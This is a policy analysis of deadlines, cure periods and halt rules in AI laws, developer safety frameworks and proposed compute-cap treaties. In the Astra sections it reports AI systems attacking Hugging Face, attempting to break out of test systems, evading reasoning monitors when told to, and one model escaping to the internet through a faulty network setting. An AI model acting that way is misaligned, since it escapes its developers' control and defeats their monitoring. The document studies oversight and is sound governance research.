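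Most of SB 53's deadlines apply after a developer is already covered by the law. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

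The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only from large developers. Violations include filing reports late, making false statements and failing to follow the company's own framework. The statute has no right to cure, so a developer that files its report on day 20, five days late, has already broken the law and must rely on the attorney general to consider the delay too minor to pursue.

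The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, but developers have a reason to delay their determination because the 72 hours don't start until they make it. The RAISE Act is not known to give developers a right to cure either.

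These maximum penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty for a single violation would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for a larger one. A cure period would therefore matter less in these states than in the EU, where the possible fine grows with the company. The case for a strict deadline also differs, because California and New York want to hear about dangerous incidents quickly, and a company that could file late without penalty would have less reason to hurry.

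### State AI laws that allow time to cure

Texas's AI law, HB 149, has applied since 1 January 2026 and grants a full right to cure. It prohibits certain uses and purposes, such as developing a system intended to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves, and has no compute threshold. Before suing, the attorney general must send the company written notice, and the company then has 60 days to correct the violation.

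The company must stop the conduct, tell the attorney general in writing that it has cured the violation, provide supporting documents and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. If it does all this in time, the attorney general cannot sue over the violation.

The penalties also depend on whether a violation is curable, ranging from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company leaves uncorrected and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that a court finds incurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. If a developer exceeded a compute cap, a court would likewise have to decide whether the violation was curable. The developer could stop training and delete the model, but it would keep what it had learned from the run, and anyone who had copied the model's parameters could go on using them.

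Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 (another act followed in 2026), gave companies a defence if they found a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The company had to find the problem itself, whereas in Texas it can wait for the attorney general's letter. Colorado's approach seems better for compute thresholds, because the developer holds the logs and outsiders see little.

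The table compares the main rules. It includes California's privacy law, whose cure period for state enforcement ended in 2023.

| Law | Line | Clock | Start | Right to cure | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | 2 weeks to notify | Crossing, or learning that it will happen | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days to report an incident; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Discovery of the incident | None | $1 million per violation |
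| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | 72 hours to report an incident | Determination that an incident occurred | None known | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Texas HB 149 | Prohibited uses and purposes | 60 days to cure | Attorney general's notice | Yes | $200,000 per incurable violation; $40,000 a day if it continues |
| California privacy law, until 2023 | Breach of privacy duties | 30 days to cure | Attorney general's notice | Yes | $7,500 per intentional violation |

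### California's 30-day cure period for privacy violations

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them. When the attorney general began enforcing it in July 2020, a business notified of a violation had 30 days to correct it. The state could not penalise a business that did so.

A year later the attorney general, Rob Bonta, reported that 75% of businesses that received a notice had complied within 30 days. The other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation. Many of the corrections were simple, such as rewriting a privacy policy or adding a link that let customers opt out of the sale of their data.

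This suggests that a short cure period can work well for failures that are cheap and easy to fix. But the figure covers only businesses that received a notice from the attorney general's office, and it doesn't measure how many businesses put off complying because they knew they would get a warning first.

That second concern motivated the opposition to the cure period. In 2019 Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, backed a bill to remove what his office called a "free pass" for businesses. The bill failed, but in November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which ended the automatic right to cure from 1 January 2023. The vote came before Bonta published his figures, so it was not a response to evidence that businesses had failed to cure.

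In June 2021, the attorney general's office notified the cosmetics retailer Sephora that it was selling customers' data without telling them and ignoring opt-out requests sent automatically by their browsers. Sephora did not correct the problems within the 30 days allowed, and in August 2022 it agreed to pay $1.2 million.

Under Proposition 24, the new California Privacy Protection Agency may still give a business time to cure a violation. When deciding, it can consider whether the business meant to break the law and whether it had tried to fix the problem before the agency contacted it. A business that waits for a warning is therefore in a weaker position than it was under the old rule.

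The 30-day period also still applies to some consumer lawsuits over data breaches, but Proposition 24 added a limit. Improving security after a breach does not cure that breach, because the stolen data is still in someone else's hands. A compute cap would need a similar limit for any model whose parameters had already left the developer's control.

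## Capability thresholds reached before safeguards are ready

A developer may discover that a model has crossed a capability threshold before building the safeguards that model needs. AI laws include few rules on what the developer must stop doing in the meantime, so the rules come mainly from policies that the largest developers have written for themselves. These policies rarely set a deadline in days. Most forbid the developer to take its next step with the model, such as releasing it, until the safeguards are ready.

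### Rules that block the next step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one with Critical capability opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

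OpenAI must protect a High model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft during development. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for a similar purpose. When a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the model's general release. For models that could dangerously accelerate AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. The framework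 doesn't set a number of days for any of these steps.

A cure period can allow a dangerous release that blocking the next step would prevent. Suppose Tarnwick, the invented developer, tests a finished but unreleased model on 1 May and finds it could give serious help with a biological weapon. Adequate safeguards will take ten weeks to build. If a rule blocks release until they are ready, nobody outside the company gets the model before 10 July. If the law instead gives Tarnwick 30 days to cure, it could release the model at once and leave it available without safeguards until 31 May.

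Like an interim restriction, the block puts the burden of delay on Tarnwick. The cure period instead exposes the public to the risk for 30 days and gives Tarnwick little reason to finish early.

But a block on the next step does nothing if the developer has already taken that step. If Tarnwick had released the model in April, for example, only a deadline would force it to act. The same problem arises if employees already use the model every day, or if a training run has no obvious next stage. Because developers often discover capabilities late, a good policy would need both a block on further steps and a deadline for repairing or reversing steps already taken. This recommendation is an inference, and none of the three companies' policies sets such a deadline in days.

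### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once explicitly committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. The first version, from September 2023, included this commitment and sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels.

By the spring of 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only if it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards and tested the model again to confirm that it did not need stronger ones. If Anthropic could not implement the safeguards immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk. It could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it had to replace the model with a weaker one, or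 delete the weights if it could not secure them. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable as the original until its security was good enough.

This was closer to a full correction rule than anything in OpenAI's framework, because it specified what should happen to an existing model. However, "promptly" could mean ten days or ten weeks, and Anthropic's own executives decided whether the temporary measures were sufficient.

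Anthropic did set itself a timetable for testing, which at first required it to repeat its tests at least every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late, which it said had posed little risk. In the same update it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The delay was minor and the reason for the extension was sensible, but a company that misses its own deadline can extend it, while a company that misses a statutory deadline cannot.

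Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will set public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publish Risk Reports, some of which outside experts will review. An appendix on competitors contains a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic has a significant lead, and only while the lead lasts.

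Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy in response to what it had learned from more than two years of using it. It mainly argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to reach the highest security levels without help.

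Critics replied that the old policy had stated clearly when Anthropic would stop, and that readers had taken it as an unconditional promise. If Anthropic had meant to pause only if its rivals accepted similar rules, it could have said so from the start. They have a point, because a promise to stop matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when version 3.0 no longer requires Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's argument about competition is a good argument for binding every developer at once, but it gives the public little reason to rely on any developer's voluntary promise.

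Some later changes have strengthened oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic amended the policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the reviewers need its approval. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has the same main sections as version 3.0.

Anthropic can still pause without having promised to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

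| Policy | What the developer may not do | Until | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology and cybersecurity) | Release the model | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Continue development | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard; safeguards must then apply during development | None |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Release the model generally or, for some thresholds, use it widely inside the company | The company finds the safety case adequate | None |
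| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Deploy the model, or train one at least as capable | The required safeguards or equivalent temporary measures are in place | "Promptly" |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No general prohibition; a promise to delay if it has a significant lead | It has a strong case that the risk is contained, or loses its lead | None |

### Precautionary classification and GPT-5.3-Codex

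Developers sometimes apply safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed the threshold, a practice known as precautionary classification. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule that out.

Developers can build the same caution into their scoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which a score of 80% counts as a warning sign. Astra scored 63% but refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests for High capability in biology. OpenAI treats the model as High, although it says laboratory studies may eventually change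 that conclusion.

Under precautionary classification, a developer's duties begin when there is serious doubt about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so developers gain less from weak testing. However, this approach will delay some harmless models until safeguards they don't need are ready. It can also cause disputes over which duties a company accepted when it applied the label.

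Such an argument followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first High model in cybersecurity but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

Days later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards were meant to stop a model from "going rogue", for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series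 of actions without human direction.

The framework gives each side some support. It uses the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but its list of safeguards for High cyber models has no condition about autonomy. The list includes protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's or users' intentions. However, it requires that protection for "large-scale internal deployment", whereas the group complained about the public release. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems the better one if OpenAI was using the model widely inside the company, but weaker otherwise.

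The answer could have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state's attorney general is not known to have acted on the allegation.

OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If California treated only the newer document as the published framework, OpenAI could break some of its own safety rules without breaking the law.

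OpenAI had tried to clarify the disputed wording in the safety report it released with the model. For a rule with legal force, that is too late, because a developer should not be able to decide what its duty means on the day it claims to have met it.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

Questions about the Critical threshold began in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, who thought a model involved appeared to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI would have safeguards that met the Critical standard before it went further. OpenAI evidently disagreed that the model was Critical, because it later called Astra, which was not involved in the attack, its first model at that level.

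On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra except where it met new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights.

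OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

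The same post sets a fixed time limit, which is rare. If monitoring flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Staff could meet this deadline because they only had to answer a narrow question and could pause the activity without first fixing the cause.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

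#### Whether OpenAI had to halt development

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework requires OpenAI to "halt" development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and work on Astra never stopped completely.

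OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt never took effect during Astra's development. In August the company had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and the framework requires extra safeguards, but not necessarily a halt, for a model that the company expects to reach that level. By the time OpenAI applied the Critical label on 1 September, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough.

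This reading is plausible, but it makes the rule weak. The developer controls when it makes the formal finding, so it can finish the safeguards first and announce both together. A stronger rule would apply the halt as soon as the developer can no longer rule out the capability.

The framework also had no standard for checking safeguards at the Critical capability level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. The 1 September announcement still relied on the April 2025 version. OpenAI described its new safeguards in blog posts and the system card, so outsiders could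 see what it had done but had no standard written in advance to judge it by.

#### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. Leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for their advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework does not require approval from anyone outside the company.

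Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work, in July. Constantin also included OpenAI's reply that the team remained.

OpenAI had substantial evidence for the safeguards, though most came from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests that attackers had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

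OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its alignment tests to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

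Even the classification depended on who ran the test. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version. To its credit, OpenAI took the more cautious view of the model's abilities. But it both bore the cost of the delay and decided when it could end, and a regulator would have good reason to separate those roles.

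#### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI has since made its next-step rule more explicit. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into research in isolated environments, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

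On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A safety review between stages would not have caught this problem, because it happened during a stage.

On 1 December, InfoCom reported a proposal by OpenAI's leaders to extend the approach to the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If perplexity improved predictably during training, developers could foresee when a model would pass a limit, much as they can with compute. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that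 perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

### Correcting a model that already exists

A halt prevents a model from becoming more capable, but the existing version is still over the threshold. The developer can correct the breach by protecting the model, limiting its use or deleting it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of Astra's saved versions and stricter isolation among the company's measures. These help protect the weights from theft but do little about harmful requests from people with legitimate access. Encryption alone also would not stop the model from misusing its own access.

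Restricting access can keep the most dangerous functions from most people while allowing useful work to continue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would apply such limits to Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept attacks under the normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Safety therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI approves and whether anyone steals an approved user's account.

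A developer can also reduce the danger without removing the capability by adding safeguards to the model or the service around it. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, or monitor its actions and stop suspicious ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and that it might miss harmful behaviour or intervene too late.

Withdrawing a model stops people from using it through the developer's service but does not undo what they have already done with it, such as finding software flaws or training other models on its answers. The developer needs a separate remedy for some of these consequences. For example, when Astra discovered previously unknown software flaws during testing, OpenAI began reporting them to the people who maintain the software.

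Deleting the model is the most complete correction if nobody else has a copy. But the developer keeps what it learned from the training run, so a rule that requires deletion would also have to restrict retraining until the safeguards are ready.

Most of these corrections fail once the weights are public, because anyone can then run a copy on their own machines.

| Correction | While only the developer has the weights | Once the weights are public |
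|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Reduces the risk of theft | Fails, because others already have copies |
| Restricting access | Keeps dangerous functions from most users | Fails outside the developer's service |
| Filtering and monitoring | Can block requests or stop harmful actions | Fails outside the developer's service |
| Training the model to refuse | Prevents much misuse | Cannot reach existing copies; others can train away refusals already in the model |
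| Withdrawal | Ends use through the developer's service | Fails, because users can keep running their copies |
| Deletion | Ends all use of the model | Destroys only the developer's copy |

Stolen weights raise the same problem, although fewer people may have them and the police may be able to recover some copies. After publishing weights, a developer can still warn people about the danger, help them repair vulnerable systems, and release a safer version of the model, but it cannot make anyone switch to the safer version.

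A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to test the model and correct any problems first. OpenAI's framework suggests training such a model further during testing, to see what outsiders could get it to do. A cure period after publication would come too late, as it does for stolen personal data, so a law should treat publishing a model over a dangerous capability threshold as a breach that cannot be cured.

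## Proposed caps that require training to stop at once

Some researchers propose an international treaty to cap the compute that any developer in the world could lawfully use to train a model. Their proposals would stop a training run when it reaches the cap, or as soon as someone finds that it has gone over. None is known to give developers or governments a fixed period to correct a breach.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council, at first made up of those two countries, would make the main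 decisions by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI acknowledges in its May 2026 *Summary* that it does not expect countries to accept the whole agreement in one step.

### Three limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Smaller runs need no permission up to 10^22 FLOP, but a government must report any run above that before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve it in writing.

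These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them. Governments could still stop anyone from making large changes to the models, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit.

The draft also requires a developer to count its operations both in their 16-bit equivalent and in whatever format it used, then take the higher figure. It sets no margin of error.

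### What a government must do about a run over the limit

Under Article IV, a government that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report it to the technical body and halt it. The run may resume only with that body's approval. The body can approve runs even above 10^24 FLOP by making exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Either member of the Executive Council can veto an exception.

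The duties therefore begin when the breach is discovered, and training must stop completely in the interim. The article does not specify how many hours the developer has to report the breach or halt training, or what would correct the breach. If the run has already finished, the clause only requires the developer to report it. Article I forbids deploying a superintelligence, but that ban would probably not cover a model slightly over the limit. A better clause would specify whether the developer must delete the model, restrict access to it or submit it for testing.

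The draft requires continuous monitoring of every large group of chips, which reduces the usual incentive to avoid looking for breaches. Monitoring could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. If the technical body cannot be confident about what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. But the duty to report and halt falls on governments, so the time limit doesn't start when a company notices an overshoot and keeps quiet. The draft does protect employees who expose it.

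Clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, may remain outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a month's delay in noticing the crossing would put the run only about 4% over the cap. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier calculations would reach the cap in seven hours, so a rule to halt on discovery works at that size only if someone is measuring the run as it happens.

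The technical body can also pause an approved run below the cap if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. This gives the agreement a partial capability threshold, but it has no fixed definition.

### The 120-day and 30-day periods

The draft agreement gives governments 120 days from its entry into force to find all clusters larger than 16 H100s, list them and bring them into declared facilities. This is a grace period for the transition to the new rules, and one of two longer periods in the draft that could be mistaken for cure periods.

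Moving chips takes time, and some countries might have to build more data-centre space first. Stopping a training run requires neither, so it is reasonable to allow months for moving chips but no delay in stopping runs. But the ban on large runs would apply from the first day, when inspectors might not yet know where all the chips were. A developer could break the ban in an undeclared facility and still move the chips to the right place by day 120.

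Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative, in which governments declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. They worry that stages would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Still, an early deadline for the largest clusters seems sensible, because they can exceed a cap fastest and are the easiest to find.

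The 30-day period concerns changes to the limits themselves. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

An emergency change could suddenly put a lawful run over the limit, which would be a passive breach. Suppose Tarnwick, the invented developer, has approval for a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and has completed 6 × 10^23 when the limit falls to 5 × 10^23. The draft makes no exception for runs already under way, so Tarnwick's government would apparently have to halt the run. If the council did not approve the change, the old limit would return after 30 days and Tarnwick could ask to resume from its last saved version, having lost a month but kept its work. Compensating Tarnwick for the idle chips would be safer than letting it continue, since the emergency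 might be real.

### Disputes and protective actions

Under Article XI, a country that suspects another of a breach notifies that country, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues chose five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

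They have reason to worry, since the 100,000-chip cluster could reach 17 times the cap in five days. Article XI does not require the accused country to pause the suspected run while it prepares its answer. The rule about switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify would help in some cases, but halting any disputed run until the dispute ends would be simpler.

If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, which has no deadline for a decision. The council can order an inspection, and the country being inspected must then give access within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities, and probably also a finding against itself. The deadlines are therefore least effective in a dispute between the two most important countries.

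Article XII lets a country take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior permission if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions range from cyberattacks on a project to military strikes on its chips. They are a last resort, and trade sanctions and other milder measures should normally come first, except in an emergency. The council reviews the actions for compliance with the agreement.

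The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. A country can therefore end the sanction by correcting its breach, but it is not guaranteed time to do so before the sanction begins.

The draft also treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, so under Article XII a run 1% over the cap through a counting error could meet one of the formal conditions for a military response. Any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and bombing a data centre over a small run that had already stopped would be neither. Even so, a government that discovered such an error might hesitate to report it. Scher and colleagues hope short deadlines will persuade countries to wait for a ruling before they act,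 but a clear rule for small accidents would probably help more.

### Other proposed caps

Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. It requires governments to prepare and regularly test plans for stopping a training run "before or immediately after" it crosses the limit. It also bans the possession and use of any model above the limit, which fills a gap in MIRI's draft by preventing a developer from keeping the result of a finished run. The treaty sets no deadline for getting rid of such a model or for settling disputes, which governments would do by negotiation or other peaceful means.

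*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits into chips so that a training run stops automatically when it is about to exceed its authorised compute. The paper describes no period for correcting overshoots, which would not occur if the chips worked perfectly.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's draft, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and two others from 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two would allow runs up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, but would also cap the speed of a cluster. The comparison lists no correction period for either plan, but this is weak evidence that they lack one, because the paper covers thresholds and verification methods and leaves the response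 to a detected violation to later research.

| Proposal | Cap on a training run | Cap on cluster speed | Response at the cap | Correction period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | None fixed | Report and halt on discovery | None |
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | None | Governments must be able to stop the run before or immediately after it crosses | None known |
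| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | Chips stop the run | None known |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | Not covered by the comparison | None known |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Not covered by the comparison | None known |

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the figure of 10^25 FLOP to Al Ramiah and colleagues, who present it more loosely, as a number that regulatory proposals often use.

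A speed cap makes a delay in stopping training less dangerous. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and running for another 30 days would put it only 2.6% over the cap. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would reach the cap in 116 days, and the same delay would put it 26% over. MIRI's draft has a much lower cap and no fixed speed limit for monitored facilities, so it can tolerate far less delay.

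### Why a run should stop immediately

The main argument for an immediate halt is that the harm might be irreversible. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. If a run produced a dangerous model, governments would have to control every use of it as well as any further training. Weights can leak, and a sufficiently capable model might resist control.

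The argument is weaker for a small overshoot, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect danger. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, exceeding the cap by 10% helps a training run about as much as a month of algorithmic progress would. The agreement would restrict the research behind such progress, but if a 10% overshoot were enough to make a run dangerous, the cap would be too high anyway.

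A grace period would also encourage racing. If a treaty gave countries 30 days to correct a breach, a government could plan to use all 30, then stop the run and keep what it had learned. Its rivals would see a run above the cap but could not tell whether it was a mistake, and they might start their own runs in case it was deliberate. This problem would arise wherever the cap was set, and it seems a stronger reason to refuse a grace period than the danger of any single overshoot.

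An unnecessary halt also does fairly little harm, because the developer can save the model and resume later, losing time and the use of its chips in the meantime. Continuing a run that should have stopped is harder to undo, so a government that is unsure whether a run is over the limit should stop it first and check the figures afterwards.

### Why a small breach might be forgiven

The first argument for tolerance is that training compute is hard to measure precisely. The earlier comparison of counting methods showed that two reasonable estimates of the same run can differ by more than a third. A developer could believe it had stopped at 9 × 10^23 FLOP while an inspector put the total at 1.2 × 10^24.

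Inspectors can prevent most of these disputes by allowing for error when they review training plans. If estimates may be up to 30% too low, inspectors could refuse any plan above 7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the true total within the cap, though developers would lose some permitted compute. MIRI's draft already requires an estimate before the run begins, so this margin would be easy to add.

Some developers would still exceed a cap by accident, for example by leaving a job running over a weekend or forgetting to count an earlier stage of training. Punishing these mistakes like deliberate violations would give governments a reason to hide them. It could also turn a bookkeeping error into an international crisis, especially under a treaty that permits military action.

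These arguments support leniency in punishing a breach, but not letting the training run continue. A treaty could require an immediate halt in every case and still exempt a small, unintended overshoot from punishment if the government reported it promptly. No known published draft combines these two rules.

### Precedents from nuclear arms control

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. The treaty is also a precedent for tolerating small breaches. Nobody could predict the force of an explosion exactly, so by most accounts the two governments agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

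A nuclear test is over in an instant, so a cure period would have made no sense. The governments instead limited the number and size of the mistakes they would forgive. The same approach suits a training run, because an overshoot is just as permanent. But an AI treaty should probably be stricter, because a developer can watch its running total and stop, while a weapons designer learns the yield only after the explosion. The treaty would also need to define "slight", perhaps as up to 5% over the cap, or developers would treat the tolerance as part of their allowance.

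Iran's heavy-water limit worked differently. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of heavy water, which is used in some reactors that can produce plutonium for weapons, to about 130 tonnes. By most accounts, Iran went over the limit twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and corrected both breaches by shipping heavy water abroad. The other countries in the deal complained about the breaches but did not abandon the deal over them.

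Iran could correct its breach because the limit applied to a stock, so removing the excess restored compliance. The nearest equivalent in MIRI's draft is the limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A university that found it had 18 could comply again by moving two to a declared site. A short cure period would be reasonable there, provided the university stopped using the chips for training in the meantime. Training a model past 10^24 FLOP can't be corrected this way, because there is no excess to remove.

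## Financial concentration limits and how AI thresholds differ

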